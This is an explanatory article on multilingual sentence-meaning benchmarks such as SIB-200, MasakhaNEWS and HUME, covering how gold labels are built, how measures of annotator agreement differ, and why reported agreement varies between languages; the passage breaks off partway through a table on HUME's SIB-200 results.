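# Multilingual benchmarks for sentence meaning and cultural variation in human judgements

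## How benchmarks use human judgements and how agreement is measured

Benchmarks for sentence meaning rank language models by how closely their output matches human judgement about texts. The judgement might be that two sentences mean nearly the same thing, that a headline is about sport, that one statement follows from another, or that a passage answers a search query. Multilingual benchmarks repeat the test in several languages, and a few cover more than two hundred. Companies consult the rankings when they choose a model for search or customer support, and researchers cite them as evidence of how well a model handles Swahili, for example, compared with English.

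Annotators, the people who label or score the items, often disagree, and reported disagreement differs from one language to the next. Culture sometimes explains the difference. But the Swahili items in a benchmark, for example, may be translations or harder than the English ones, or two students may have labelled them while ten paid specialists labelled the English items. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how researchers turn judgements into answers and compute agreement, because the usual formulas can give very different numbers for the same annotations.

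### The tests

Many of these benchmarks test embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, typically several hundred, so that texts close in meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022), the best-known collection of such tests, describes how to compare cosine similarity with human judgements.

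In semantic textual similarity (STS), annotators score how close two sentences are in meaning, often from 0 to 5. The model embeds both sentences, and the benchmark computes the cosine between the embeddings. The model's score is the Spearman correlation between the cosines and the human scores across all pairs. This correlation depends only on how closely the model's ranking of the pairs matches the annotators' ranking.

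Sentence clustering means sorting texts into groups, usually by topic, without access to the topic labels. The model embeds the texts, and a standard algorithm called k-means, which is given the correct number of topics, sorts the embeddings into groups. V-measure then compares these groups with the gold ones.

Reranking starts from a query and a list of passages, some of which annotators have judged relevant. The software ranks the passages by their cosine similarity to the query. For each relevant passage, it calculates what fraction of the passages ranked at or above it are relevant, and the mean of these fractions is the query's average precision. If the two relevant passages rank first and third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. The model's score is the mean average precision over all queries.

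Entailment is harder to evaluate with cosine similarity. Annotators read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether the hypothesis follows, contradicts the premise, or does neither. A language model that reads both sentences together can predict the three labels directly. For an embedding model, researchers can recast the task as pair classification, where each pair has a yes/no label and the score reflects how well the cosine separates the yes pairs from the rest. But the cosine is the same whichever sentence comes first, so it cannot capture the direction of entailment. For example, "A spaniel is asleep" entails "A dog is asleep", but the reverse does not hold.

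### From judgements to gold labels

All of these tests need one answer per item that is treated as correct, called the gold label. For similarity scores, it is usually the average of the annotators' scores. For categories, it is usually the majority's choice, and *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) describes this kind of aggregation as the most widely adopted way to deal with disagreement. If two of three annotators choose "follows" and one chooses "neither", the gold label is "follows". A model that answers "neither" then scores zero, the same as a model that gives an answer no annotator chose.

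Some gold labels are assigned without anyone judging the text they are attached to. Benchmark builders can take a topic label from the section of a website where a text appeared, or copy a label from an English sentence to its translations (label projection). Agreement among speakers of the target language is then unknown, even if the models' scores look precise.

When several people judge the same items, researchers report inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which independent annotators give the same judgement. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to the measures in use, James (2026) warns that scores from different measures are not always comparable because the measures rest on different assumptions.

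### Agreement on groupings

When two people sort sentences into unnamed groups, there are no labels to compare, but their agreement can be measured on pairs of sentences. Suppose Ana sorts six sentences into {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, while Ben sorts them into {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. Six sentences make 15 pairs. Ana puts 6 pairs together and Ben puts 3 together, and 2 of these pairs are the same (sentences 1 and 2, and sentences 5 and 6). Both also keep the same 8 pairs apart. They therefore agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, a share of 0.67, which is called the Rand index.

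Some of that matching would happen if Ben sorted blindfolded. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) takes it out. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, give the general form:

ARI = (index − index expected by chance) / (maximum index − index expected by chance)

The chance model keeps the sizes of each person's groups and shuffles which sentences go into them. The index is the number of shared pairs, here 2. The number expected by chance is 6 × 3 / 15 = 1.2, and the formula sets the maximum at the average of 6 and 3, which is 4.5. ARI is therefore (2 − 1.2) / (4.5 − 1.2), or about 0.24. Identical groupings score 1, and random groupings average 0. A negative value means fewer shared pairs than expected by chance.

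V-measure works from uncertainty instead. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, combine two properties. Homogeneity is high when each group contains sentences from only one gold class, and completeness is high when each gold class stays together in one group. Both use entropy, the average uncertainty, in bits, about which group a sentence belongs to:

homogeneity = 1 − (uncertainty about the gold class once the group is known) / (uncertainty about the gold class beforehand)

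Completeness (c) uses the same formula as homogeneity (h), with the gold classes and the groups swapped. V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two, 2hc / (h + c).

Ana's grouping serves as the gold standard, and its two equal classes carry 1 bit of uncertainty. Ben's groups {1,2} and {5,6} each fall within one of her classes, so they leave no uncertainty about Ana's class. His group {3,4} is split between her classes, which leaves 1 bit for a third of the sentences. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.33 bits, so homogeneity is 0.67. In the other direction, Ben's three equal groups carry 1.58 bits, of which 0.92 remain once Ana's class is known, so completeness is 0.42. The harmonic mean of the two scores is about 0.52.

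So the same two groupings get 0.24 from one measure and 0.52 from the other. Most of the gap comes from where each scale has its zero. Keep Ben's three pairs and deal the six sentences at random into two classes of three. There are 20 equally likely deals. In 12 of them the overlap has exactly the shape that Ana and Ben produced, with a V-measure of 0.52 and an ARI of 0.24. In the other 8, every one of Ben's pairs is split down the middle, and V-measure is 0 while ARI is −0.36. Averaged over all 20 deals, ARI is 0 and V-measure is 0.31. More than half of Ben's 0.52 was there for anyone who sorted with their eyes shut. (His ARI is no triumph either, since 12 blind deals in 20 match it. Six sentences are far too few.)

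Someone who puts each of the six sentences in its own group gets a V-measure of 0.56 against Ana's grouping, higher than Ben's score, even though this groups nothing together. Homogeneity is perfect because a group of one cannot mix classes, and completeness stays above zero. The ARI for the same grouping is exactly 0.

The V-measure score that random sorting earns depends on the number of items and groups, although Rosenberg and Hirschberg argued that the measure can compare any two clustering solutions regardless of those numbers. Only its bounds, 0 and 1, stay fixed. Vinh and colleagues generated 10,000 random groupings at each setting, including one with 30 items and five true classes. Normalised mutual information, which is closely related to V-measure, rose steadily as the random groupings used more groups, and the effect was most visible when there were few items per group. ARI stayed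 near 0 throughout. *Adjustment for chance in clustering performance evaluation*, part of the documentation for the programming library scikit-learn, reports the same result for V-measure itself and advises against using unadjusted scores to compare algorithms that output different numbers of clusters.

V-measure's lack of correction for chance matters less when ranking embedding models on one dataset. K-means gives every model the same number of groups, so chance adds roughly the same amount to each score. It matters more when comparing scores across datasets with different numbers of topics, or between models and people who choose their own number of groups. In *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025), two people sorted 30 research papers by subject. The ARI between the two was −0.001, which is chance level, while their average V-measure against the gold categories was 0.49. These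 results do not contradict each other, because the first compares the two people with each other and the second compares each person with the gold categories. Still, with 30 papers, chance may account for a good part of the 0.49.

### Agreement on categories

When annotators choose from named categories, the simplest figure is raw agreement, the share of items on which they chose the same one. Chance is a problem here too, and the standard correction has the same shape as ARI:

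coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, computes chance agreement from how often each person uses each category. If Ana says yes with frequency a and Ben with frequency b, they would agree by chance with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Fleiss' kappa handles more annotators by computing chance agreement from everyone's pooled frequencies and observed agreement from the share of annotator pairs that agree on each item.

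Suppose Ana and Ben label 100 items. Both say yes on 90, only Ana says yes on 5, and only Ben says yes on the other 5. Raw agreement is high, at 0.90. But each says yes to 95 items, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which means they agreed slightly less often than if each had labelled at random with the same share of yes answers.

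Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call this a paradox and recommend statistician Kilem Gwet's coefficient, AC1. For yes/no labels, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall proportion of yes answers. This estimate peaks at 0.5 when yes and no are equally common and shrinks as one answer becomes more common, on the assumption that people who nearly always say yes are mostly recognising clear cases and guessing little. In this example, estimated chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89.

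The gap also appears in real data. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, reports one pair of raters whose judgements of schizoid personality disorder gave a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On a common verbal scale, the same diagnoses show "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1.

In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) say they do not think AC1 repairs kappa. To see why, we can replace Ana and Ben in the example with two people who ignore the items and say yes at random 95% of the time. The third coefficient in the table fixes chance agreement at 0.5.

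| Measure | Chance agreement assumed | Ana and Ben | Two random yes-sayers (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | none | 0.90 | 0.905 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.905 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Fixed baseline | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| AC1 | 0.095 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The random pair gets an AC1 of 0.90. So when one label is much more common than the other, two people with no skill can get a high AC1, while two people who would agree on almost everything a user cares about can get a kappa near zero. In Ana and Ben's case, kappa does reflect a real disagreement, since at least one of them said no to each of ten items but they never both said no to the same one. That is a serious problem if the benchmark is meant to identify the rare "no". Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and publishing raw agreement and the frequency of each label beside it.

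### Agreement on scores

Similarity scores from 0 to 5 need a different measure, because a score of 4 is much closer to 5 than a score of 0 is. Spearman correlation replaces each set of scores with ranks and measures how well the ranks match. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and D is the sum of squared differences in rank. If annotators rank four sentence pairs 1, 2, 3, 4 and a model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, then D is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

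As James points out, correlation measures association, not absolute agreement. If one annotator scores every pair exactly one point below another, their scores correlate perfectly. This is convenient for evaluating models, because their cosine similarities don't range from 0 to 5. But it can hide differences between languages. If Hindi speakers gave systematically higher scores than Spanish speakers to the same pairs, a Spearman correlation within each language would not reveal the difference.

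Split-half reliability measures how stable the averaged score is. Researchers randomly split each item's annotations into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across all items. They repeat this with new random splits and take the mean correlation. Averages vary less than individual judgements, so split-half reliability tends to be higher than the correlation between two annotators. If any two annotators' judgements correlate at 0.5, the averages of two groups of four will correlate at about 0.8. A benchmark with a split-half reliability of 0.8 and one with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 may therefore have annotators who agree equally well.

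### Five reasons agreement can differ between languages

Suppose a benchmark has a reported kappa of 0.70 for English and 0.40 for Swahili. At least five factors could explain the gap, alone or together, and each would require a different study.

When the Swahili items were translated from English, translation is the first explanation to consider. Translators have to resolve some ambiguities and inevitably introduce others. For example, English "you" does not show whether the speaker is being formal, but many languages require a choice. Clumsy wording also leaves annotators guessing at what the original meant. To isolate the effect of translation, a researcher would keep the underlying items and the instructions fixed and have the same bilingual annotators judge both versions in a random order, with enough time between them to forget the first. A cheaper check is to commission two independent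 translations into the same language and attribute any difference in agreement between them to the wording.

Many benchmarks collect new texts in each language instead of translating them, so the items differ between languages. One language may have more borderline cases. A different mix of labels can also change kappa a lot, even when the annotators are equally careful. When 95% of Ana and Ben's labels were yes, their raw agreement of 0.90 gave a kappa of −0.05. If yes and no were equally common, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Correlations also drop when most pairs are in the middle of the scale, because annotators then have little order to agree on. To isolate the effect of the items, a study has to keep the language, annotators and instructions constant and change only the item set. Comparisons between languages should use parallel items, or at least items matched on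 the frequency of each label and the spread of scores.

The annotators and their instructions are a third source, and probably an underrated one. Trained linguists annotate differently from crowdworkers, and people who have discussed the hard cases beforehand annotate differently from those who haven't. Guidelines are also translated, and the scale changes if its top point means "same meaning" in one language and "very similar" in another. To isolate these effects, a study should keep the language and the items fixed and vary only the pool of annotators or only the guidelines.

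Differences in agreement between languages can also arise by chance. With 30 sentence pairs and an observed correlation of 0.70, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.85. With 1,000 pairs, it narrows to between 0.67 and 0.73. Two languages with 30 pairs each can easily show correlations of 0.75 and 0.60 even if the true correlation is the same in both. Unlike the other factors, sample size cannot be controlled by matching it across languages, because each sample of 30 remains just as noisy. A reliable comparison requires more items and confidence intervals on the difference between the correlations. More items will not help, though, if each language has only two annotators, since one careless annotator can then determine the figure for a whole language.

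Low agreement among speakers of one language is weak evidence of a cultural difference. Two populations could each be unanimous and still give opposite answers to the same question. Better evidence is a gap between populations that is larger than the gap between random halves of one population. To test for this, a study can keep the items, language, instructions and recruitment method the same and vary the population, for example by asking English speakers in Nigeria, India and Ireland to judge identical English sentences. But people who share a language with another population may be less typical of their own, and an English-only study would miss judgements that depend on Swahili wording.

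Low agreement within a language could reflect cultural differences among its speakers. For example, a benchmark's table groups Arabic annotators from Morocco and Iraq together, even though they may differ culturally. Checking for such differences requires each annotator's labels and some record of where the annotators come from.

### Disagreement as error or as information

Plank argues that more agreement between annotators is not always better. She uses the term "human label variation" for differences that reflect plausible readings, as distinct from errors such as lapses of attention. It is fair to assume that "Does this image contain a bird?" has a single true answer, but often not that "Is this comment toxic?" does, and questions of the second kind are common in language. She cites work on entailment by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data.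 Taking a majority vote removes that variation, and a model tuned to the majority labels learns to give high-confidence predictions even on items where people disagree.

Her remedy is to release every annotator's labels and score models against the whole distribution. If 60% of people chose "follows" and 40% chose "neither", a model that assigns those probabilities should score better than one that assigns 100% to "follows". Measures such as cross-entropy already work this way, because they penalise a model for giving low probability to answers that people chose.

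The case for a single gold label is partly practical. Accuracy requires one right answer, and estimating a distribution requires many annotators per item. The money for ten judgements on one sentence could instead buy one judgement on each of ten sentences. A better argument is that much disagreement is noise from misreading and boredom, and a majority vote cancels a good deal of it. Some researchers also drop low-agreement items, so that they test models only where people know the answer. Plank replies that filtering wastes data and can make trained models worse, but she grants that distinguishing error from meaningful disagreement is an open problem.

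The two sides would expect different results from a second group of annotators. If the first group splits 60/40 on an item and a new group recruited in the same way does too, the split is a property of the item, and a gold label discards it. If the new group splits 95/5, the first split was mostly noise, and the majority vote correctly removed it. With few annotators per item, researchers cannot distinguish these cases.

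If 52% of Spanish speakers and 48% of Hindi speakers call a pair of sentences equivalent, majority voting in a multilingual benchmark gives the pair opposite gold labels in the two languages, even though a four-point difference is well within sampling error for any ordinary panel. A model that gives the same answer in both languages is then marked wrong in one of them.

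## SIB-200, where topics were labelled in English and copied to 204 languages

SIB-200 tests whether a model can identify the topic of a sentence in 205 languages and dialects. Adelani, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people label only the English version of each sentence, then copied the label to the other 204, so a sentence can't have different gold labels in Spanish and Hindi. Copying the labels gave many languages their first public test of language understanding, but it also means that nobody chose a label by reading the sentence in any of those 204 languages.

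### How a sentence gets its label

The sentences come from Flores-200, a collection for testing machine translation. It has 3,001 sentences from 842 web articles, according to *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced it. The English originals come from Wikinews, the travel guide Wikivoyage and the children's books of Wikijunior, and professionals translated them into the other languages. The public part has 2,009 sentences.

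Each Flores article already had a topic, but sentences within one article can be about different things, so Adelani and colleagues labelled each sentence separately. Four native English speakers, all co-authors, chose among 15 categories. Ten were the existing article topics (crime, disasters, entertainment, geography, health, nature, politics, science, sports and travel), and the team added business, religion, technology, education and "uncategorized". The last was for sentences that fitted no other category or gave too little context, such as "In Berlin, police estimated 6,500 protestors".

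Fleiss' kappa for the four annotators was 0.44. Based on how common each topic is among the final labels, chance agreement was probably between 0.10 and 0.15, so two annotators gave a sentence the same topic about half the time.

A sentence was given a topic if at least two of the four annotators chose it, unless the other two agreed on a different one. For example, a sentence with two votes for health, one for science and one for nature was labelled "health". This rule settled 1,695 sentences, and the lead annotator decided the other 314, about one in six.

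One of those was "The major organ of the circulatory system is the heart, which pumps the blood". Two annotators called it science and two called it health, and neither pair was clearly mistaken. The lead annotator had to pick one, and that choice became the gold label in English and in every translation. A model that prefers the other answer in every language is therefore marked wrong 205 times. If the benchmark had kept the votes, as Plank recommends, it would show an even split.

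The team then removed half the sentences. They dropped everything uncategorized, along with five topics that had 80 sentences or fewer each (business, disasters, crime, education and religion), and merged science and technology into one topic. They also dropped "nature" because it often conflicted with science and geography, and a classifier did significantly worse in preliminary experiments when they included it. This left 1,004 sentences in seven topics, ranging from 252 on science and technology to 83 on geography.

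Dropping a contested category makes topic labelling look more clear-cut than it is. Adelani and colleagues trained XLM-R, a language model pretrained on text in 100 languages, on the English sentences. It reached 92.5% accuracy with the seven topics and 82.3% with all 14. Some of that drop comes from having more options and fewer examples of each. But the team had chosen the seven partly by what a classifier could learn, so a high score is expected. The agreement score of 0.44 covers all 2,009 sentences and all 15 categories, not just the 1,004 sentences kept for the final test. Agreement on those is probably higher, but the paper doesn't report it separately.

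### What copying a label assumes

Label projection works only if the translation keeps the topic and readers of each language draw the borders between topics where the four English speakers drew them. A perfect translation would keep the topic, but readers of another language could still draw those borders differently.

Some Flores sentences cast doubt on whether a topic label chosen in English can be copied to every translation, though they may not all be among the 1,004 in SIB-200. One example is "Hsieh also argued that the photogenic Ma was more style than substance". Anyone who follows Taiwanese politics will recognise Ma Ying-jeou, a former president, and label the sentence as politics, but someone who doesn't might guess that Ma is an actor. The Japanese translator wrote out both men's full names, which gives Japanese readers a clue that the English annotators didn't have. Taguchi,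 Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, count these additions as errors, but the full names make the topic easier to identify.

More often, translation weakens the clue to a sentence's topic. Taguchi and colleagues asked a native speaker of each of four languages to check Flores translations. The speaker of Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, reported that it has no widely accepted word for a goal in football or a pit stop in motor racing. Neither this speaker nor the speaker of Asante Twi, a language of Ghana, knew how to translate a sporting "season". In South Azerbaijani, the translator had translated the name of a racing car, Black Beauty, as the ordinary words for "black" and "beautiful". Readers may not recognise such a sentence as being about sport unless it has another clue, such as a mention of a race.

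The second assumption can fail even when the translation is flawless. One Flores sentence begins "Suits are standard business attire" and then explains how coworkers address each other. This is travel advice for a visitor, but someone who works in such an office would say it is about business, which SIB-200 no longer has as a topic. Whether a description of a place counts as travel also depends on where the reader lives, and "travel" is the second-largest of the seven topics, with 198 sentences.

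Some indirect evidence suggests that the copied labels usually fit. Besides XLM-R, Adelani and colleagues trained a simple classifier separately in each language. It had no earlier training on any language and used only which short word sequences occurred in a sentence. It scored 59.9% in English, 62.8% on average across the 21 language families, and 61.3% in the Atlantic-Congo family, which includes Yorùbá and isiZulu. If translation had scrambled the topics in African languages, the classifier should have done much worse there than in English. With 204 test sentences, a score of 60% in a single language is uncertain by about seven points either way, so the check is coarse. It also can't detect the second kind of failure, because a classifier can learn the English speakers' idea of "travel" from Twi words whether or not Twi speakers share it.

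SIB-200 therefore cannot show whether agreement differs between languages. It has one kappa, for English. Agreement in Hausa is neither high nor low in this dataset, because nobody measured it. (The HUME study later had people cluster some of these sentences in several languages.)

The large gaps between the models' scores in different languages appear to reflect the models' training more than differences between the languages or cultures themselves. XLM-R scored 92.1% in English and 53.7% in the Nilotic languages of East Africa, but it scored above 80% in almost every language for which its original training data had included at least 0.1 gigabytes of text. On N'Ko, a West African language with its own script, XLM-R got 23.2%, slightly less than it would have got by answering "science/technology" every time. The simple classifier got 70.3% on the same N'Ko sentences, so the topics could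 be identified from the text, but XLM-R could not read the script.

### Errors in the translations

Reviewers scored the quality of Flores-200 translations from 0 to 100, and a language needed at least 90 to be included. *No Language Left Behind* nevertheless reports overly literal translations and excessive borrowing, especially in languages seldom used for formal writing.

Native speakers have since found many more errors. *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022) checked individual Yorùbá words in a random 57% of the predecessor dataset, Flores-101, and found misspellings, inconsistent spellings and wrong tone marks. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the public sentences in those four languages and rewrote the faulty ones. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task* (Dale, Burchell and colleagues,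 2025) reports revisions to two more languages.

| Language | Sentences checked | Share with errors or revisions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 2,009 | 35% | Abdulmumin and colleagues |
| isiZulu | 2,009 | 21% | Abdulmumin and colleagues |
| Xitsonga | 1,012 | 8% | Abdulmumin and colleagues |
| Northern Sotho | 2,009 | 6% | Abdulmumin and colleagues |
| Jinghpaw | 50 | 98% | Taguchi and colleagues |
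| South Azerbaijani | 50 | 76% | Taguchi and colleagues |
| Asante Twi | 50 | 46% | Taguchi and colleagues |
| Japanese | 50 | 32% | Taguchi and colleagues |
| Norwegian Bokmål | full revision | about 67% | Dale and colleagues |
| Moroccan Tamazight | full revision | 36% | Dale and colleagues |

These shares can't be used to rank the languages by quality, because some checkers were stricter than others. The Norwegian team, for example, also removed anglicisms and stiff word-for-word phrasing. Even within Hausa, reviewers corrected 632 of the 997 sentences in one half of the data and only 70 of the 1,012 in the other. The corrections in the second half were heavier, which suggests that its reviewers corrected only serious faults.

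Most of these errors, such as a missing tone mark or an English month name in an isiZulu sentence, should not change the topic. Errors that destroy a sentence's meaning can make its copied label wrong. Taguchi and colleagues counted these "critical" errors separately and, in 50 sentences per language, found none in Asante Twi, 1 in South Azerbaijani, 4 in Japanese and 13 in Jinghpaw.

In one of the Jinghpaw cases, the original sentence was about police asking protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic was building up. Translated back into English, the Jinghpaw version has unnamed people telling others to move sideways and to organise the houses blocking the way. A reader who saw only that sentence would have no reason to think of a protest. In Hausa, a translator replaced the name of the American organisation Planned Parenthood with the words for "parents" and "planned", which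 hides the name from readers who know it.

If all 13 critical errors in Jinghpaw hid the topic, about a quarter of the copied labels in that language would no longer fit their sentences. The true share is probably lower, since a badly garbled sentence can still keep its topic. The estimate is also rough, because it comes from one checker and 50 consecutive sentences, which at the usual Flores rate come from only about 14 articles. When a label no longer fits, a model that classifies the sentence correctly may be marked wrong, and this mostly affects languages where models already score low.

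SIB-200's count of 205 may also include the same language more than once under different names. Abdulmumin and colleagues list complaints from Flores users that the Moroccan, Najdi, Mesopotamian and Ta'izzi-Adeni Arabic versions are nearly identical to Standard Arabic, and that the Cantonese translations are really Mandarin.

### MasakhaNEWS, labelled by native speakers

*MasakhaNEWS* (Adelani, Masiak and colleagues, 2023) instead used speakers of each language to label news articles in 16 languages widely spoken in Africa, including English and French. Volunteers from Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers working on African languages, read each article's headline and first two sentences, then chose one of seven topics or "uncategorized".

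| Language | Kappa | Annotators | Topics kept | News source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| isiXhosa | 0.89 | 3 | 5 | Isolezwe |
| Hausa | 0.85 | 5 | 7 | BBC |
| French | 0.83 | 3 | 5 | BBC |
| Amharic | 0.81 | 5 | 4 | BBC |
| English | 0.81 | 7 | 6 | BBC |
| Yorùbá | 0.80 | 5 | 5 | BBC |
| Kiswahili | 0.72 | 4 | 7 | BBC |
| Naija (Nigerian Pidgin) | 0.66 | 4 | 5 | BBC |
| Igbo | 0.65 | 4 | 6 | BBC |
| chiShona | 0.63 | 3 | 4 | Voice of America, Kwayedza |
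| Oromo | 0.63 | 3 | 4 | BBC |
| Tigrinya | 0.63 | 2 | 6 | BBC |
| Lingala | 0.56 | 2 | 4 | Voice of America |
| Somali | 0.55 | 3 | 7 | BBC |
| Luganda | none | 1 | 5 | Gambuuze |
| Rundi | none | 1 | 6 | BBC |

Here agreement does differ between languages, from 0.55 to 0.89, and the people judging were reading their own language. But each language had its own articles, so the design can't show whether Somali speakers have less settled ideas about news topics than isiXhosa speakers. For English, the team collected only articles that the BBC had already filed under one of six sections, which removed many borderline cases in advance. For the other languages, it collected everything on the site. The isiXhosa articles came from a different publisher.

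The annotators also had help from a classifier, which the team trained on the first 200 articles they labelled by hand and any labels the news sites supplied. After that, the annotators only corrected its predictions. Two annotators who both accepted a prediction counted as agreeing, even if neither would have chosen that label unprompted. How often this happened presumably depended on how good the classifier was in each language.

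The number of annotators also varied. All four languages with five or more annotators have a kappa of at least 0.80, while the two languages with two annotators have kappas of 0.56 and 0.63. Adding annotators does not by itself raise Fleiss' kappa, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps training or experience. Hausa, Yorùbá and Igbo are all major languages of Nigeria, and their articles all came from the BBC, but their kappas are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.65. Culture might explain some of this variation, as might the choice of the four people who labelled the Igbo articles.

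Kappa for English was 0.44 in SIB-200 and 0.81 in MasakhaNEWS. That difference of 0.37 is larger than the range between languages in MasakhaNEWS, which is 0.34. The SIB-200 annotators had isolated sentences and 15 categories, while the MasakhaNEWS annotators had a headline with two sentences of context, eight categories and pre-sorted articles. The two groups of English speakers were also different. Still, if the set-up can change kappa this much, the gap between Somali and isiXhosa needs no cultural explanation.

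### From labels to clusters

SIB-200 began as a classification test that first gives a model 701 labelled sentences. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a large multilingual expansion of MTEB, describes how a labelled dataset becomes a clustering test. The software draws several sets from a sample of the texts and runs the usual k-means and V-measure test on each.

Using the dataset for clustering instead of classification makes the annotators' conventions matter more. In classification, a model can learn from the 701 labelled examples whether this team tends to put anatomy, for example, under health or science. In clustering, the model never sees a label, so grouping the heart sentence with other medical sentences raises or lowers its score depending on which topic the lead annotator chose. But the sentences and labels are the same in every language, so a difference in V-measure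 between Hausa and French must come from the model, the translation or the sampling, rather than from easier items or a different mix of topics.

SIB-200 was still in use in June 2026, when Hugging Face's *MMTEB* page listed it as a clustering task in the second version of the multilingual benchmark and noted that its English labels had been transferred to the other languages. The page also listed MasakhaNEWS as both a classification and a clustering task. Enevoldsen and colleagues excluded machine-translated datasets from the benchmark but accepted SIB-200 because people had translated it. However, Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that much of the Hausa text was machine-translated, because many of its odd word choices matched the output of Google Translate.

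Other researchers have reused the SIB-200 labels. *Fleurs-SLU* (Schmidt, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) matched them to recordings of people reading Flores sentences aloud, creating a topic recognition test with 692 hours of speech in 102 languages. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) compares language models' scores on SIB-200 with how similarly they represent a sentence and its English counterpart. Models tended to score better in languages where the two representations were more similar, with moderate to strong correlations. Similarity to English may well help a model understand a language, but some of the correlation could come from how the test was built, because the gold labels record how English speakers read the sentences. A model that treated every Hausa sentence exactly like its English original would get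 the same score in both languages, even if Hausa speakers would have labelled some of the sentences differently.

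## HUME, where people took the embedding tests in five languages

SIB-200 has scores for many models but none for people, so it is hard to tell whether a V-measure of 0.60 is poor or about as good as anyone could manage. El Assadi and colleagues built HUME to compare models with people. They cut 16 MTEB datasets down to a size that a person can finish, and had people do the same reranking, classification, clustering and similarity scoring as the models. They scored people's answers against the gold labels with the same formulas they used for the models, on a scale to 100.

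### Three annotators, five languages

Twelve of the datasets are in English only. The other four each come in three or four of the five languages (English, Arabic, Russian, Danish and Norwegian). Together, the 16 datasets make 26 combinations of task and language, each with 20 to 50 items.

Three co-authors did all the annotation. They were men aged 20 to 35 who work in language technology and speak the languages they judged at a native or near-native level. Two people did each English task, but only one did each task in the other languages, so HUME can measure agreement between annotators only in English. Its Arabic, Danish, Norwegian and Russian scores show how well one annotator matched the gold labels, so they depend on the labels as much as on the annotator.

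The models' scores relied on information that the annotators did not have. For classification, MTEB trains a simple classifier on labelled examples for each model, and for clustering, it gives k-means the correct number of topics. The annotators saw no gold labels and made up their own groups. El Assadi and colleagues wrote the annotators' guidelines from the task descriptions in the original papers, because many MTEB datasets have no public annotation protocol.

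Human baselines in AI research are often weak. In *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (2025), Wei and colleagues reviewed 113 of them, found shortcomings in the methods, and published a reporting checklist. El Assadi and colleagues report their sample sizes, annotator numbers and item-level agreement, so readers can check many of their conclusions against the reported figures.

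### People came fourth overall, but first outside English

People averaged 77.6 over the 26 combinations. The best of the 13 embedding models, Jasper, averaged 80.1. Two other models scored higher than people, who ranked fourth of fourteen, 0.1 points ahead of fifth place.

On the 16 English tasks, Jasper averages about 89 and people 77, which puts people eighth. On the 10 tasks in other languages, Jasper averages about 67 and people 79, and no model gets above 70. Jasper's full name marks it as an English model, and it ranks first overall because most of the tasks are in English. With equal numbers of English and non-English tasks, people would have come first.

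El Assadi and colleagues count a difference as significant when the best model's score falls outside a 95% interval around the people's score. This happens in 14 of the 26 cases. The model scores higher in 12 of them, all in English, and people score higher in the other two, both in Arabic.

Part of that pattern comes from how HUME calculated the intervals. For English clustering and reranking, the interval is the range between the two annotators' scores, which is narrow if they do equally well. On one English news reranking task, it runs from 91.3 to 94.1. A single annotator has no range, and the intervals for the other languages match a standard formula for percentages applied to 30 items, which makes them more than 20 points wide. On English Wikipedia reranking, the best model's 90.6 counts as a significant win over people's 82.4. With that formula, the people's interval would reach about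 92, and the win would no longer be significant.

All 13 embedding models date from 2025 or earlier, so 80.1 is not a guide to what the best models can do now.

### Language models as annotators

Nine large language models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also took the tests. Unlike embedding models, they give answers directly. El Assadi and colleagues left out clustering because they had trouble getting consistent groupings from the models. On the remaining 19 combinations, people averaged 81.2 and the best language model, GPT-4.1 mini, averaged 76.1.

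About 70% of that gap comes from reranking, where people scored 88.3 and GPT-4.1 mini 77.2. GPT-5 nearly matched people in classification, scoring 78.9 against their 79.1, and the best language model trailed them by 1.5 points in similarity scoring. The reranking comparison is less direct than the others because people marked each passage as relevant or not, while the language models ranked the passages. El Assadi and colleagues conclude that language models should support human annotators rather than replace them. That is a fair reading of the averages for 2025 models, but the results for individual datasets are more useful because they give a third set of answers to compare when people and the gold labels disagree.

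### SIB-200 and the claim about cultural context

For SIB-200, the annotators sorted 30 sentences in each language into groups. English speakers chose the gold topics, and Adelani and colleagues copied them to every translation.

| Language | Annotators | People's V-measure | Reported interval | Best embedding model | ARI between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1 | 76.0 | 58.4–87.8 | 78.8 | not measured |
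| Russian | 1 | 68.1 | 50.2–81.9 | 77.7 | not measured |
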